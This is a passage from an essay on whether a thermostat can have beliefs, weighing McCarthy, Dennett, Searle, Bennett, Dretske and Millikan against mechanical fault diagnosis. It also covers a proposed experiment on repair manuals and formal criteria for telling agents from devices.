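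Participants would then diagnose faults in a simulated house, including a misreading sensor, a stuck valve, cut wires and a wrong setting. Most of the faults should not appear in the manual, so that participants have to reason and can't rely on memory. They could read the lever, compare thermometers, feel the radiator or look at the contacts before choosing a remedy. The main measure would be the share of faults for which they chose the right remedy. The researchers should also count the checks participants made and how often they replaced a working part.

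At least one task should test whether the mental manual misleads people. For example, participants could be asked to choose a setting that warms a cold house as quickly as possible. Someone who pictures the thermostat as wanting heat might turn it up too far, as some of Kempton's informants would have done for other reasons. If the mental manual helped people find badly placed sensors but also made them overheat their houses, its value would depend on how often each problem arises.

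Participants would finish the diagnoses before explaining a fault in their own words and saying whether the thermostat literally believes anything, because asking earlier might suggest the idea to them. Their answers would show whether the manual written in mental terms changed their vocabulary or their beliefs as well as their repairs. The manual might well improve the repairs of people who firmly deny that a thermostat believes anything.

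The experiment would have to be much larger than those on robots. Suppose people with the mechanical manual choose the right remedy 60% of the time and the mental manual raises this to 70%. With one fault per person, a standard calculation for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) / 0.1² ≈ 353

people in each group. Giving each person several faults would reduce the number needed, but by less than one might expect, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other.

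McCarthy said only that the word "think" would help *some* users, so an average difference of zero would not refute him. The researchers would have to name the likely beneficiaries in advance. These could be children, adults who don't already understand thermostatic control, or people who readily take the intentional stance. Researchers might identify the last group with a questionnaire like the one developed for robots in *The Intentional Stance Test-2* (Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska, 2021). If the mental manual helped one of these groups more than the mechanical manual did, McCarthy would have been right about the blanket. If both manuals improved on the bare instructions by the same amount in every group, the benefit would come from knowing what the sensor responds to, and "think" would be only a stylistic choice.

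## Whether belief talk explains a fault better than mechanics does

McCarthy thought that people could often trace a machine's fault to a false belief. Dennett seems to have ruled this out eight years earlier, in 1971, when he wrote that only the physical stance allows us to predict a malfunction, except in the occasional system designed to fail after a certain time. The other stances don't allow this because predictions from the design stance assume that the parts work, and predictions from the intentional stance also assume that the design is good. His examples of malfunctions included an unplugged computer and a flooded one.

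### Predicting a fault and tracing one

Dennett and McCarthy disagree less than this suggests, because Dennett was writing about predicting a fault and McCarthy about diagnosing an existing one. Nobody could predict from a thermostat's beliefs and goal that dirt will get between its contacts. But once a fault exists, we may be able to predict how the thermostat will behave, depending on the kind of fault.

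Dennett's intentional stance allows for misinformation, so we can still use it when a thermostat's sensor reads 6°F high. Anyone who knows about the error can predict when the heat will come on and go off, without knowing why the sensor misreads. But suppose a valve is stuck open. The thermostat correctly believes that the upstairs is too hot and has the goal of making it OK, so we predict that the hot water will stop, but it keeps flowing. Since the thermostat's belief and goal were right, we can't correct the prediction by ascribing different ones and have to add a fact about the valve.

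In *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), his notes on a lecture, McCarthy replied to Dennett that not every malfunction forces us to take the physical stance. A person who notices that an alarm clock is running slow can predict when it will ring without knowing whether it contains gears or transistors. McCarthy added that we can often predict human malfunctions from a person's false beliefs or stubborn pursuit of a subgoal that conflicts with a main goal.

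The clock is a good counterexample to the claim that only the physical stance works, but it doesn't show that we need to attribute beliefs. "It loses ten minutes a day" is enough to predict when the clock will ring, just as "it reads six degrees high" is enough for the thermostat. McCarthy accepted in the same notes that repairmen use a combination of the design and physical stances. He claimed only that people often know things about a thermostat that they can best express in terms of beliefs and goals.

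Belief explanations also give way to mechanical ones sooner for a thermostat than for a person. In *True Believers*, the published version of the lecture, Dennett (1981) argued that any false belief needs a special history, made up mostly of true beliefs. A man may falsely believe something because he truly believes that Jones told him so and that Jones is clever, and we can go on to ask why he thinks Jones is clever. If a thermostat falsely believes that the room is at 66°F because a draught is cooling its coil, the explanation reaches mechanics after one step.

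### A furnace that heats a hot room

Reversed wiring is harder to explain in terms of beliefs than a misreading sensor is. Suppose an installer connects a furnace to a thermostat made for air conditioning, whose contacts close when the room is warmer than the set point of 68°F.

| Room at the start | Belief | Contacts | Furnace | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 72 | "Too hot": true | closed | on | The room gets hotter |
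| 64 | "Too cold": true | open | off | The room gets colder |

The thermostat's belief is true in both rows and its goal is still for the room to be OK, so the principle of rationality would lead us to predict the opposite action each time.

We could keep the principle by changing what we ascribe to the thermostat. Perhaps it falsely believes that furnaces cool rooms, or perhaps it wants the room to be as far from 68 as possible. Each suggestion fits both rows. A repairer who accepted the second might try moving the lever, but that would only change the temperature the room moves away from. The false belief is more helpful because it directs attention to the connection. However, no state of the thermostat represents what furnaces do, and the only way to correct this "belief" is to change the wiring or the thermostat.

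Dennett admitted that a damaged thing can stop fitting its usual description. He asked how anyone would draw the wiring diagram of a partly melted amplifier. He thought that when people contradict or deceive themselves, there may similarly be no fact about exactly which beliefs they have. The reversed thermostat seems to be such a case, because nothing in it determines whether it has a false belief about furnaces or a broken link between a true belief and an action.

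Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, objected that Dennett's approach leaves us unable to describe ordinary mistakes in reasoning, because Dennett's intentional systems are ideally rational and people are not. Dennett had said that when a prediction about a person fails, we first look for something the person didn't know or wanted more, and only then question their rationality. Stich's counterexample was a boy at a lemonade stand who gives him two cents too little change. Stich's first thought is that the boy isn't yet good at sums, not that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat him. An astronaut may also see an asteroid through the window and still forget to allow for its gravity when setting the controls.

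Stich wanted to keep beliefs and desires but drop the ideal of perfect rationality. We could then say that the reversed thermostat has a true belief and a sensible goal but makes a mistake in getting from them to an action. But he recognised that some mistakes are too blatant to explain this way. He imagined Otto, whose job is to order an evacuation if a red light flashes. If he doesn't, he can't excuse himself by saying that he knew the rule, saw the light and was paying attention, but that it never occurred to him to do it. We would look for a hidden belief or motive, because we can't imagine making that mistake ourselves.

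The reversed thermostat makes Otto's mistake every time. Calling the boy bad at sums at least suggests that he will do better with smaller amounts or a pencil, but calling the thermostat bad at reasoning suggests nothing that we couldn't learn from the wiring. I think Stich is right about people, but Dennett's advice to change stance is better for this fault.

### Bennett's unity condition

Where a belief explanation does fit a fault, a mechanical explanation usually fits as well, so we need a reason to prefer one of them. Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, proposed a rule for this, which he called the **unity condition**. A system has genuine beliefs and goals only if some class of its behaviour meets two requirements:

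- a single belief-and-goal account covers it, on which the system acted each time because it thought that this was the way to get the same kind of thing;
- no single mechanical generalization covers it.

Bennett called a generalization mechanical if all its inputs are of one sensory kind and all its outputs are of one motor kind, allowing for a few adjustable quantities. An animal looking for food doesn't fit any such generalization. It may run, climb, dig or keep still, in response to all sorts of sights, sounds and smells. The inputs have in common only that they are evidence that the animal can get food, and the movements only that they are likely to get it. Saying that the animal does what it thinks will bring it food therefore captures a pattern that a description of its muscles and nerves would miss. It also lets us predict that the animal will go after a rabbit, though not how.

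A thermostat fails the condition. The one in Bennett's example closes its switch when its temperature falls to 66°F and opens it when its temperature rises to 70°F. This mechanical description covers everything the thermostat does without mentioning 68°F as a goal. Bennett concluded that in such a case the mechanical account should prevail and that the belief account is false. Searle dismissed the idea of thermostats with beliefs, but Bennett thought there was something to learn from trying it.

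Bennett's sentence also explains faults well. It is about the thermostat's temperature, not the room's, so it correctly predicts what the switch does in the cases of the draught, the candle and the hot radiator. It covers the dead band too, which the belief and the goal couldn't explain. The sentence alone isn't enough to show that something is wrong, because that depends on what temperature somebody wants in the room. But that is a fact about the household, and it doesn't require the thermostat to want anything.

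The possibility of error does not give the thermostat a better claim to beliefs on Bennett's account. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, revised the account to allow for animals that make mistakes. An animal's surroundings no longer had to be ones in which it could get food, only significantly similar, given its senses, to surroundings in which it could. A thermostat in a draught seems to fit, since its surroundings resemble a cold room, where closing the contacts would be the right response. It still fails because the resemblance lies only in the temperature of the coil, so a single sensory kind covers all the inputs.

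Davidson objected that the unity condition implies a creature could lose its beliefs when somebody discovered a single mechanism behind its behaviour. Bennett answered that the condition depends on whether there is a single mechanism, not on whether anyone knows about it. Peacocke objected that, under the condition, a creature with only one way of catching flies would have no genuine beliefs about catching them. Bennett accepted this for a creature in which one kind of stimulus triggers one kind of movement, but said the creature would satisfy the condition if many different clues triggered the movement.

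Bennett thought that how well beliefs explain a pattern depends on how many mechanisms lie behind it. They explain it very well when there are thousands, and only so-so in many intermediate cases. An ordinary thermostat is at the bottom of this scale.

He also considered a weaker justification for belief talk, that we often don't know the mechanism, and thought it would be a sad day for belief and desire if we could do no better. For a repair, though, this justification may be good enough. Most of McCarthy's reasons for ascribing beliefs concern limits on what people can find out or work out. The owner of an electric blanket who reads that the control will "think" the room is hot may move the control off the radiator, even if the sentence is literally false. Dennett called the intentional interpretation of a thermostat a handy crutch for people with little mechanical aptitude. Bennett's condition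 doesn't count against using the interpretation this way, only against McCarthy's further claim that the ascription is legitimate.

### One belief structure, many mechanisms

McCarthy's best defence of that further claim is that beliefs vary less from one thermostat to another than mechanisms do. Dennett similarly argued that people don't understand an engine until they realise that many different devices could fill a spark plug's socket and do its job.

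This doesn't satisfy Bennett's condition as he stated it, because the condition concerns the behaviour of one system, and each thermostat still has a single mechanism. It would be strange if the thermostat in my hall acquired beliefs because a factory had started making a different model.

If we extend the condition to whole families of machines, McCarthy's defence succeeds only if a mechanical generalization has to describe the inner workings, since no single description of those covers all thermostats. But Bennett defined these generalizations by the kinds of input and output, and in those terms the family is uniform. In every heating thermostat, a circuit closes when the sensor's temperature falls a certain amount below the setting, whatever the sensor is made of. McCarthy's observation is a good reason to describe thermostats at a level above metals and resistances, but the design stance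 already provides such a description. Its terms "reading", "setting" and "output" are as constant across the family as the beliefs are.

A more versatile thermostat would have a better claim to having beliefs. Dennett imagined one with an eye that could recognise people huddled and shivering, an ear for hearing them say how cold it was, and enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. It would also choose the boiler's fuel, buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping.

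Suppose this thermostat wrongly concludes that the house is freezing. It runs the boiler, orders extra fuel and checks the windows for draughts. "It believes the house is freezing" explains all three actions and gives the repairer one thing to correct. An engineer could trace the actions to a single stored record, but would probably identify the record by what it was about. In an ordinary thermostat, a false belief only makes the furnace run or stop at the wrong time. Since there is just one effect to explain, a repairer loses little by leaving the belief out.

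### Beliefs chosen to fit

Dennett warned against explaining behaviour with beliefs chosen after the fact. He pointed out that someone could treat the lectern in his lecture room as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. They would then correctly predict that it would stay put. Dennett disqualified the lectern because the ascription added no predictive power, since we already knew what the lectern would do and had tailored its beliefs and desires to match.

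Attributing beliefs to a device is especially tempting when it has a fault, since the person explaining the fault usually knows what has gone wrong. Saying that the stuck valve in McCarthy's house believed the upstairs still needed hot water would tell us only that the valve stayed open, just as attributing a belief to a lectern would tell us only that it stayed put.

A better explanation has consequences we can check. Someone who sees the reversed thermostat heating a room at 72°F might say that it wants the room to be hot. If so, it should also heat a room at 64, but it doesn't. "It wants the room to be far from 68" survives this test, although it is an odd way to describe a wiring fault. Attributing a false belief to a thermostat that misreads the temperature works even better. If the thermostat believes a room at 62 is at 68, a thermometer beside the sensor should show a lower temperature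 than the display. Unlike the lectern's belief, this one is not empty. But "the sensor reads six degrees high" leads to the same check.

### Diagnosis without beliefs

Engineers can find faults without attributing beliefs to a machine. Raymond Reiter's *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (1987) sets out a general method. The engineer describes how the parts of a system behave when they work, then compares that description with observations of the system. If the two contradict each other, at least one part must be faulty.

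Let SD be the description of the system, OBS the observations, and AB(c) the statement that component c is abnormal. A diagnosis is a set Δ of components that makes the following consistent, where no smaller set contained in Δ would do so:

SD ∪ OBS ∪ {AB(c) : c is in Δ} ∪ {¬AB(c) : c is not in Δ}

In other words, we assume that the components in Δ are faulty and all the others work, and check whether the contradiction disappears.

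McCarthy's house gives us three components to consider: the upstairs thermostat, the upstairs valve and the furnace thermostat. We need the following facts about them:

- a working upstairs thermostat signals "off" when the upstairs is too hot;
- a working valve stops the hot water when it receives that signal;
- a working furnace thermostat keeps the reservoir at the right temperature;
- the upstairs cools down if no hot water reaches it.

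The upstairs has been too hot for hours and isn't cooling. If the upstairs thermostat and the valve both worked, the water would have stopped and the rooms would have cooled, so at least one of them must be faulty.

| Only this part is faulty | Does the contradiction disappear? |
| --- | --- |
| Upstairs thermostat | Yes, it may not have signalled "off" |
| Upstairs valve | Yes, it may have stayed open |
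| Furnace thermostat | No, the other two would have stopped the water at any temperature |

We have ruled out the furnace thermostat as the cause without going near the furnace. If a repairer then finds that the upstairs thermostat is signalling "off", the valve is the only remaining possible cause.

Johan de Kleer and Brian Williams, in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (1987), added a way to choose the next measurement. It uses the probability of each fault and favours the measurement expected to leave the least uncertainty. Suppose that valves fail twice as often as thermostats and that only one part has failed. The probabilities are then 2/3 for the valve and 1/3 for the upstairs thermostat, and the uncertainty is

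−(2/3) log₂(2/3) − (1/3) log₂(1/3) ≈ 0.92 bits.

The repairer should check the thermostat's signal, because doing so would reduce this to zero, while measuring the reservoir's temperature would not reduce it.

This method has an advantage over asking which belief is false. McCarthy began with two possible false beliefs, and the actual fault was neither, whereas the valve is on this method's component list from the start. Reversed wiring is no special problem either, because the method only requires finding that a connection doesn't behave as described.

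But the method can find only the kinds of failure that its description allows for. When a sensor hangs beside a hot radiator, all the parts work, so an engineer would have to list among the assumptions that can fail that the air at the sensor is as warm as the rest of the room. If the lever is at 62 and the user wants 68, the system is doing what it should, so the method finds no contradiction and gives no diagnosis. The belief-and-goal description can represent both cases, but so can a plain list of reading, setting and output. These cases therefore don't show that a repairer needs the mental words.

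### Comparing an agent with a device

Researchers have also looked for mathematical criteria for when to describe something as an agent, but they have not yet agreed on a definition. *Math for AI safety* (2026) treats precise definitions of "goal" and "belief" as work still to be done. It suggests starting by treating an agent either as a maximizer of expected utility or as an active predictor.

One proposal turns Dennett's choice of stance into a calculation. Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compared two ways of describing a system. A "device" description is a rule that goes directly from inputs to outputs. An "agent" description gives a goal and assumes that the system pursues it more or less optimally. If both kinds of description are equally likely beforehand, then

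P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

where M_g is the probability that the agent descriptions give to the observed outputs, averaged over all the possible goals, and M_d is the corresponding probability for the device descriptions. Simpler descriptions can receive more weight in these averages.

Orseau and colleagues compared agent and device descriptions of a triangle moving around a simulated grid that contained four coloured balloons. Their calculation favoured the agent description by more than 900 to 1 when the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, and strongly favoured the device description when it ran in circles or followed the walls. They suggested that the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right" is enough to describe the wall-follower, although we may be tempted to say that it wants to avoid walls. However, the only goals in their calculation were the four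 balloons, so they did not compare the rule with a goal of avoiding walls.

"Agents and Devices: A Relative Definition of Agency" discusses the thermostat only informally and places it on a "knife edge". It treats the device description, "if temperature is below the command, start heating", as about equally simple as the agent description, "make sure the temperature is close to the command".

The dead band favors the mechanical description. Suppose we record whether the furnace is on in ten different cycles, each time when the room is at 68°F. The rule "on at 67, off at 69, otherwise no change" predicts the furnace's state correctly every time. An agent that wants only to keep the room between 67 and 69 has no reason at 68 to prefer the furnace on or off. Orseau and colleagues' agents choose at random between equally good actions, so the probability of matching all ten observations is (1/2)¹⁰,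 or 1/1024. If the two descriptions were equally probable beforehand, the probability that the thermostat is an agent would now be about 0.1%.

If we add a desire not to switch the furnace unnecessarily, the agent description can predict the furnace's behavior as well as the rule does. But the addition makes the description longer, and so less probable before we observe the thermostat. Whether the two descriptions end up about equally probable therefore depends on which goals we are willing to give the thermostat.

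This criterion isn't much use for detecting faults. The reversed thermostat has a simple rule ("heat when the temperature is above the command") and goal ("keep away from the command"), so it is about as close to the knife edge as a working thermostat. The criterion also can't distinguish a thermostat that wants 68°F and reads 6°F high from one that wants 62°F and reads correctly, because both run the furnace at exactly the same room temperatures.

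### Whether the thermostat would adapt

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) criticised this approach on two grounds. First, the behaviour of a system that makes only a single either-or choice is already so simple that mentioning a goal can't shorten the description. This seems to apply to a thermostat, which only opens and closes a circuit. Second, the approach considers only what a system actually does, so it might count a rock as an agent if it happened to be the perfect size to block a pipe.

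By their own definition, a system is an agent if it would change its way of choosing actions once those actions had different effects. They illustrated it with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but because of ice it goes the way it chose only 75% of the time and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

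0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it chooses left, with probability 0.30. Now suppose the ice gets worse and the mouse slips 75% of the time. The two probabilities change places, and a mouse that knew about the ice would start choosing left.

Kenton and colleagues showed how to test for such adaptation. The experimenter changes how the world responds to an action, gives the system a chance to learn about the change, and checks whether its decision rule changes too. If the system is adapting for the sake of the action's effects, it should stop responding to such changes once the action no longer has any effects.

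They imagined altering a thermostat's heater so that it cools the room. An existing thermostat would not adapt, so it isn't an agent by their definition. But if its designers had known about the change, they would probably have designed it differently, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent.

The altered heater is very similar to reversed wiring. The thermostat keeps sending the signal that moves the room further from the set temperature, and a person has to notice and fix it. But if the self-checking heating system that McCarthy wanted detected that the room got colder whenever it called for heat, it might try the opposite signal. It would then count as an agent independently of its designers. Saying that it believes this signal warms the room would also become informative, because the system could lose that belief.

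*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) builds on the same definition and requires an agent to have a model of how its actions lead to outcomes. It classes a thermostat as reactive, with no such model of its own, because the model is implicit in the design. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) also does not count the thermostat as an agent, because it merely reacts and can't evaluate alternatives, even though modern thermostats may use predictive algorithms. The paper bases this judgment partly on what most people would want to say. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) treats the set point as a minimal mandate, but calls the thermostat a "delegated system" rather than a delegated agent because it only compares the temperature with the set point and does not appraise what matters.

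### Goals chosen by the observer

Other researchers doubt that the thermostat alone can determine the answer. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) requires an agent to have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. Whether a thermostat meets these conditions depends on the chosen frame of reference. For example, we could draw the boundary around the thermostat alone or include the furnace, and we could attribute the goal to the thermostat or to the person who moved the lever.

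In *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024), McGregor, timorl and Virgo developed a mathematical version of Dennett's stance, in which an observer interprets a system as having states that combine features of beliefs and desires. They showed that every system, including a thermostat or a lectern, has at least a trivial interpretation of this kind. They also found that such an interpretation can specify a system uniquely only if the system is deterministic, a condition that an idealised thermostat meets. The sequel, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), develops the theory for systems described only by their outward behaviour.

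*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) interprets a machine's internal states as beliefs about a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem in which the agent can't observe everything relevant. Even a machine with no outputs can have a consistent interpretation of this kind, which agrees with McCarthy's view that a thermostat with cut wires still knows the room is cold. But a consistent interpretation doesn't have to match the actual room, so a repairer can't use its consistency to determine whether the belief is true.

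The observer's choice also affects whether there is a fault at all. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) has an observer specify a set of good outcomes and then treat the system as an agent whose goal is to stay within it. The resulting beliefs and norms belong to the observer as much as to the system, and another observer may choose differently. The thermostat that reads 6°F high with its lever at 68 is failing if the good outcomes are room temperatures from 67 to 69, but it is regulating the room successfully if they are temperatures from 61 to 63. The coil, the contacts and the furnace behave the same way in both cases. To find out which set to use, the observer has to look at the lever or ask the person who lives there.

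## Whether a thermostat can be mistaken at all

Explaining a thermostat's fault by a false belief assumes that something in the thermostat can be false, and it is not obvious that a bent strip of metal can be. A stone warmed by the sun can be hotter than the air without being mistaken about the air's temperature. If the bend in a thermostat's coil is likewise only an effect of heat, then nothing in the thermostat is false, and a repairer who speaks of a false belief is describing what she wanted the thermostat to do.

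### Searle's objection

The best-known attack on McCarthy's view of thermostats is Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Its main target was "strong AI", the claim that a computer running the right program literally understands things and has other mental states. Searle quoted McCarthy's remark that machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs, and asked readers to think hard about what would make this true of "the hunk of metal on the wall".

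Searle said he would not argue against McCarthy's claim. He thought the study of mind starts from facts such as people having beliefs and thermostats not having them, so any theory that contradicts them is false. But he did say that a real belief would need content and conditions of satisfaction, meaning whatever has to be so for the belief to be true. It could also be strong or weak, anxious or secure, dogmatic or superstitious. He added that if thermostats had beliefs, minds would be everywhere, and the theory could no longer explain how a mind differs from a liver.

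Conditions of satisfaction matter here because nothing can be mistaken without them. Whether a thermostat can have anxious or dogmatic beliefs matters less, since a person can be calm and still be wrong about the temperature.

Searle accepted that people say things like "The thermostat perceives changes in the temperature". He thought we find it natural to extend our own intentionality to our tools because they are extensions of our purposes. (Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean being about something, which has no special connection with intending.) He wrote that any intentionality computers appear to have is solely in the minds of the people who program and use them.

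Searle supported this with a thought experiment, the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book in English. People pass in Chinese symbols, and he follows the rules to pass other symbols out. His answers look like a native speaker's. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, because the man does everything the program requires and still understands no Chinese. A coil thermostat runs no program, so the argument doesn't apply to it directly. But it is at least as hard to see how a coil could understand what its position stands for.

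A thing has **derived intentionality** when it has meaning only because people give it that meaning. Dennett and Haugeland (1987) illustrate this in *Intentionality* with the printed sentence "Napoleon was exiled to Elba". The ink marks are about Napoleon only because people who have beliefs about him use them to communicate.

Something with only derived meaning can still be wrong. A map that shows a bridge in the wrong place is wrong, although the map has no mind. So a thermostat's reading can be too high even if Searle's objection is right. The objection rules out only the claim that the thermostat itself holds a false belief.

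### McCarthy's reply

In a short reply in April 1980, McCarthy said that Searle had misunderstood him and that he was not proposing a "pantheistic notion" on which telephones, light switches and calculators all have beliefs. Searle had stretched the claim. In the sentence Searle quoted, McCarthy ascribed beliefs to most machines "capable of problem solving performance", and Searle extended this to most of the machines in the room.

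McCarthy himself set a narrower condition for usefully ascribing beliefs to a system. Ascribing beliefs must be the best way to express someone's knowledge about the system, and the beliefs must satisfy axioms like those in his 1979 paper. He wrote that thermostats *sometimes* meet this condition.

McCarthy then compared a thermostat's beliefs to the numbers 0 and 1. Nobody needs a number system to deal with an empty set or a set with one member, since "there are no chairs" and "there is a chair" will do. But a number system without 0 and 1 would be awkward, because 5 − 5 and 5 − 4 would have no answers and every rule for subtraction would need exceptions. In the same way, he thought, a formal theory of belief has to cover the simple cases as well as the interesting ones.

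The comparison with zero is a good reason to count a thermostat's state as a trivial case of belief only if we already know that it belongs on the same scale as a person's belief. Zero belongs with five because both can be the number of members in a set. Searle denied that a thermostat's state and a person's belief have even that much in common, so the comparison assumes the point in dispute. It also doesn't explain what would make a thermostat's belief false.

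In *Can Computers Think?*, Searle recalled asking McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had. McCarthy named the same three as in his 1979 paper, except that each was about the temperature "in here". Whether a thermostat beside a radiator is mistaken depends on how much of the room "here" covers.

### What a reading of 68 means

Suppose two rooms are at 62°F and the thermostat in each reads 68°F. One thermostat is beside a radiator, which has warmed the air around the coil to 68°F. The other is well placed, but its coil reads 6°F high. Whether either thermostat is wrong depends on what a reading of 68°F means.

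| Meaning of the reading | Thermostat beside the radiator | Coil that reads 6°F high |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The room is at 68 | false | false |
| The air at the coil is at 68 | true | false |
| The coil has bent to its 68 position | true | true |

A thermostat counts as mistaken less often when the meaning assigned to its state is closer to its mechanism. With the meaning in the last row, no thermostat is ever wrong, so "false belief" can't explain any fault.

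If a state means whatever causes it, a radiator that warms the air around a thermostat cannot make its reading mistaken. Let H be "the room is at 68" and R be "the room is cooler than 68, but a radiator has warmed the air at the coil to 68". If the coil is accurate, the thermostat reads 68 when H or R is true. On this theory, the reading means "H or R", which is true every time the reading occurs. Philosophers call this difficulty the **disjunction problem**, because a statement of the form "H or R" is a disjunction.

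The problem also arises for people. *Robot Intentionality IV*, a set of course notes from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, describes someone who sees a cow in a field late in the evening and believes that a horse is there. The belief is false, but if beliefs meant whatever caused them, it would be the true belief that the field contains either a horse or a cow in poor light.

Dennett and Haugeland describe the same difficulty in a soft-drink machine that accepts US quarters. A quarter and a well-made slug put the machine into the same state. It is a quarter-detector, rather than a slug-detector or a quarter-or-slug-detector, only because of the shared intentions of its designers, builders, owners and users, not because of anything inside it.

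We can learn little from causes alone about whether a thermostat is mistaken. The coil that always reads 6°F high is in its 68 position exactly when the air around it is at 62. If we went by causes alone, that position would mean 62, and the thermostat would never have made a mistake. The only evidence that it means 68 is the number on the scale, which people put there.

### Dretske's appeal to function

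The philosopher Fred Dretske tried to explain how a physical state could be wrong. According to the Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi notes, he started from a compass. Its needle points to magnetic north because of the Earth's magnetic field, whether or not anyone is looking. Dretske counted this as a simple form of original intentionality, the kind that does not come from users. But a compass can't be mistaken. If someone holds a strong magnet nearby, the needle points to the magnet, and only a hiker who then walks the wrong way has made a mistake. By the same reasoning, a thermostat beside a radiator isn't mistaken when it responds to the radiator's heat.

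To make room for error, Dretske added the idea of a function. If a state has the function of indicating F, then it still represents F when something else, G, sets it off, and on that occasion it misrepresents. Applied to a thermostat, the idea works like this:

1. The coil bends with the temperature of the air around it, which in most places is close to the temperature of the room.
2. For that reason, makers use the bend to control a furnace. The bend now has the job of indicating the room's temperature.
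3. Beside a radiator, the coil bends to 68 in a room at 62. It has failed at its job, so it is wrong about the room and not merely right about the radiator.

Appealing to the thermostat's job rules out "H or R", since nobody would give a thermostat the job of detecting either a warm room or a warm radiator. It is less helpful in choosing between the room and the air at the coil. Makers who warn customers not to hang a thermostat near a radiator know that the coil responds only to nearby air. They might say that the coil's job is to track that air and the installer's is to find a spot where the air is typical of the room. If so, a coil hung near a radiator still does its job perfectly.

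Another problem is that people gave the thermostat's coil its function. According to the notes, Dretske wanted *natural* functions, which a thing has regardless of how we interpret it. The human body is a better candidate, because it also keeps its temperature within a narrow range, but nobody designed or installed the cells that sense it. If those cells can misrepresent the temperature, their error doesn't depend on anyone's plans. Searle would have objected even to this, because he thought that functions always depend on an observer.

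The same notes raise a problem about explanation. A vending machine responds to a coin's size, weight and material, but not to its value. Similarly, if the brain responds only to a belief's physical properties, what the belief is about may make no difference to what a person does. The problem is fairly clear in a thermostat, where the warm coil opens the contacts in the same way whether its reading of the room is true or false. A false reading explains why the tenant is cold after the furnace stops, but not why the furnace stopped. At most, the usual link between the coil and the room's temperature explains why somebody wired the coil to the furnace.

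### Millikan and the thermostat that changes hands

Ruth Millikan also ties error to function, but on her account a thing's function depends on what it was selected for. Dennett and Haugeland use her term "proper function" for the purpose that brought their vending machine into existence. Because a proper function depends on a machine's history, a machine can have one that it has never performed. A thermostat that has read 6°F high since it left the factory has never given the correct air temperature, but each reading is still an error because its makers built that model to read air temperature.

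A device's proper function can change. Dennett and Haugeland imagine moving a vending machine built for US quarters to Panama. A standard machine could not distinguish US quarters from the quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984, which American mints struck from the same stock. Once the machine is in use there, accepting a quarter-balboa is correct and accepting a US quarter is a mistake, though nothing inside the machine has changed.

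They agree with Millikan that selection determines when the machine's acceptances begin to mean something. If the local Pepsi-Cola franchise holder chose the machine because it can detect quarter-balboas, the first one it accepts counts as a correct identification. If the machine reached Panama by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, although later ones may mean something once people notice that the machine is useful.

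Suppose a grower buys a second-hand house thermostat to control a greenhouse. The first time its contacts close there, they indicate that the greenhouse is cold. If the same thermostat had instead fallen off a van and landed in the greenhouse, its contacts might also close on the first cold night, but it would be neither right nor wrong about the temperature, because nobody had selected it for anything there.

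People select which thermostats to make and keep, and it is hard to find another source for a thermostat's function. Natural selection can favour senses that work because an animal whose senses mislead it may starve, whereas a thermostat that misreads stays on the wall until a person replaces it. Even the Nest learning thermostat learns its schedule by a standard that its engineers chose.

Dennett and Haugeland count Dretske and Searle among those who think that minds have original intentionality, and Millikan and themselves among those who doubt it. That disagreement is about people. On both Dretske's and Millikan's functional accounts, a thermostat can be wrong only by a standard that people have supplied.

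### When designer, installer and tenant disagree

People may supply more than one standard for whether a thermostat is mistaken. Suppose a thermostat set to 68 hangs near a radiator in the hall of a flat. It reads 74, which is the temperature of the air around it. The rest of the hall is at 70, and the back bedroom, where the tenant works, is at 64. The furnace is off.

| Person | What the reading is meant to match | Temperature there | Error |
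| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Designer | The air at the coil | 74 | none |
| Installer | The hall | 70 | 4°F too high |
| Tenant | The back bedroom | 64 | 10°F too high |

The same thermostat state is correct, slightly wrong or badly wrong, depending on whose purpose we judge it by. By the installer's standard, the reading is wrong, but the furnace is rightly off because the hall is too hot.

The remedies differ as well. Nothing needs repair by the designer's standard. By the installer's standard, someone should move the thermostat along the hall, where it would read 70 and the furnace would stay off. That would correct the reading but leave the tenant as cold as before. A sensor in the bedroom is needed only to serve the tenant's purpose.

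We can't settle a thermostat's function by asking who selected it, because the designer selected the coil, the installer selected the wall, and the tenant may have selected neither. If the current user's purpose decided the function, nobody could ever fool a thermostat. A child who held a candle under one to stop the furnace would be using it as a candle-operated switch, and it would be working perfectly. A function therefore has to last longer than a single use, though it is hard to say how much longer. Dennett and Haugeland ask how long a track record a machine needs before its function has changed, and they treat this as a practical question about how best to talk.

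A landlord might have put the thermostat beside the radiator to save fuel. The landlord would then have intended what the tenant calls a fault, and no examination of the thermostat would reveal this.

### "The A is too F"

Dennett questioned whether a thermostat's states are about temperature at all. In *True Believers*, "going along with the gag", he at first allowed it about half a dozen beliefs, more than McCarthy had, including that the boiler is on or off. He then took most of this back because a thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. Attached to other equipment, its control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Dennett therefore replaced the words with letters, so that the thermostat can believe that the A is too F or too G, and that if it wants the A to be more F it should do K.

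| Equipment | A | F | G | K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heat sensor and boiler | the room | warm | cold | light the boiler |
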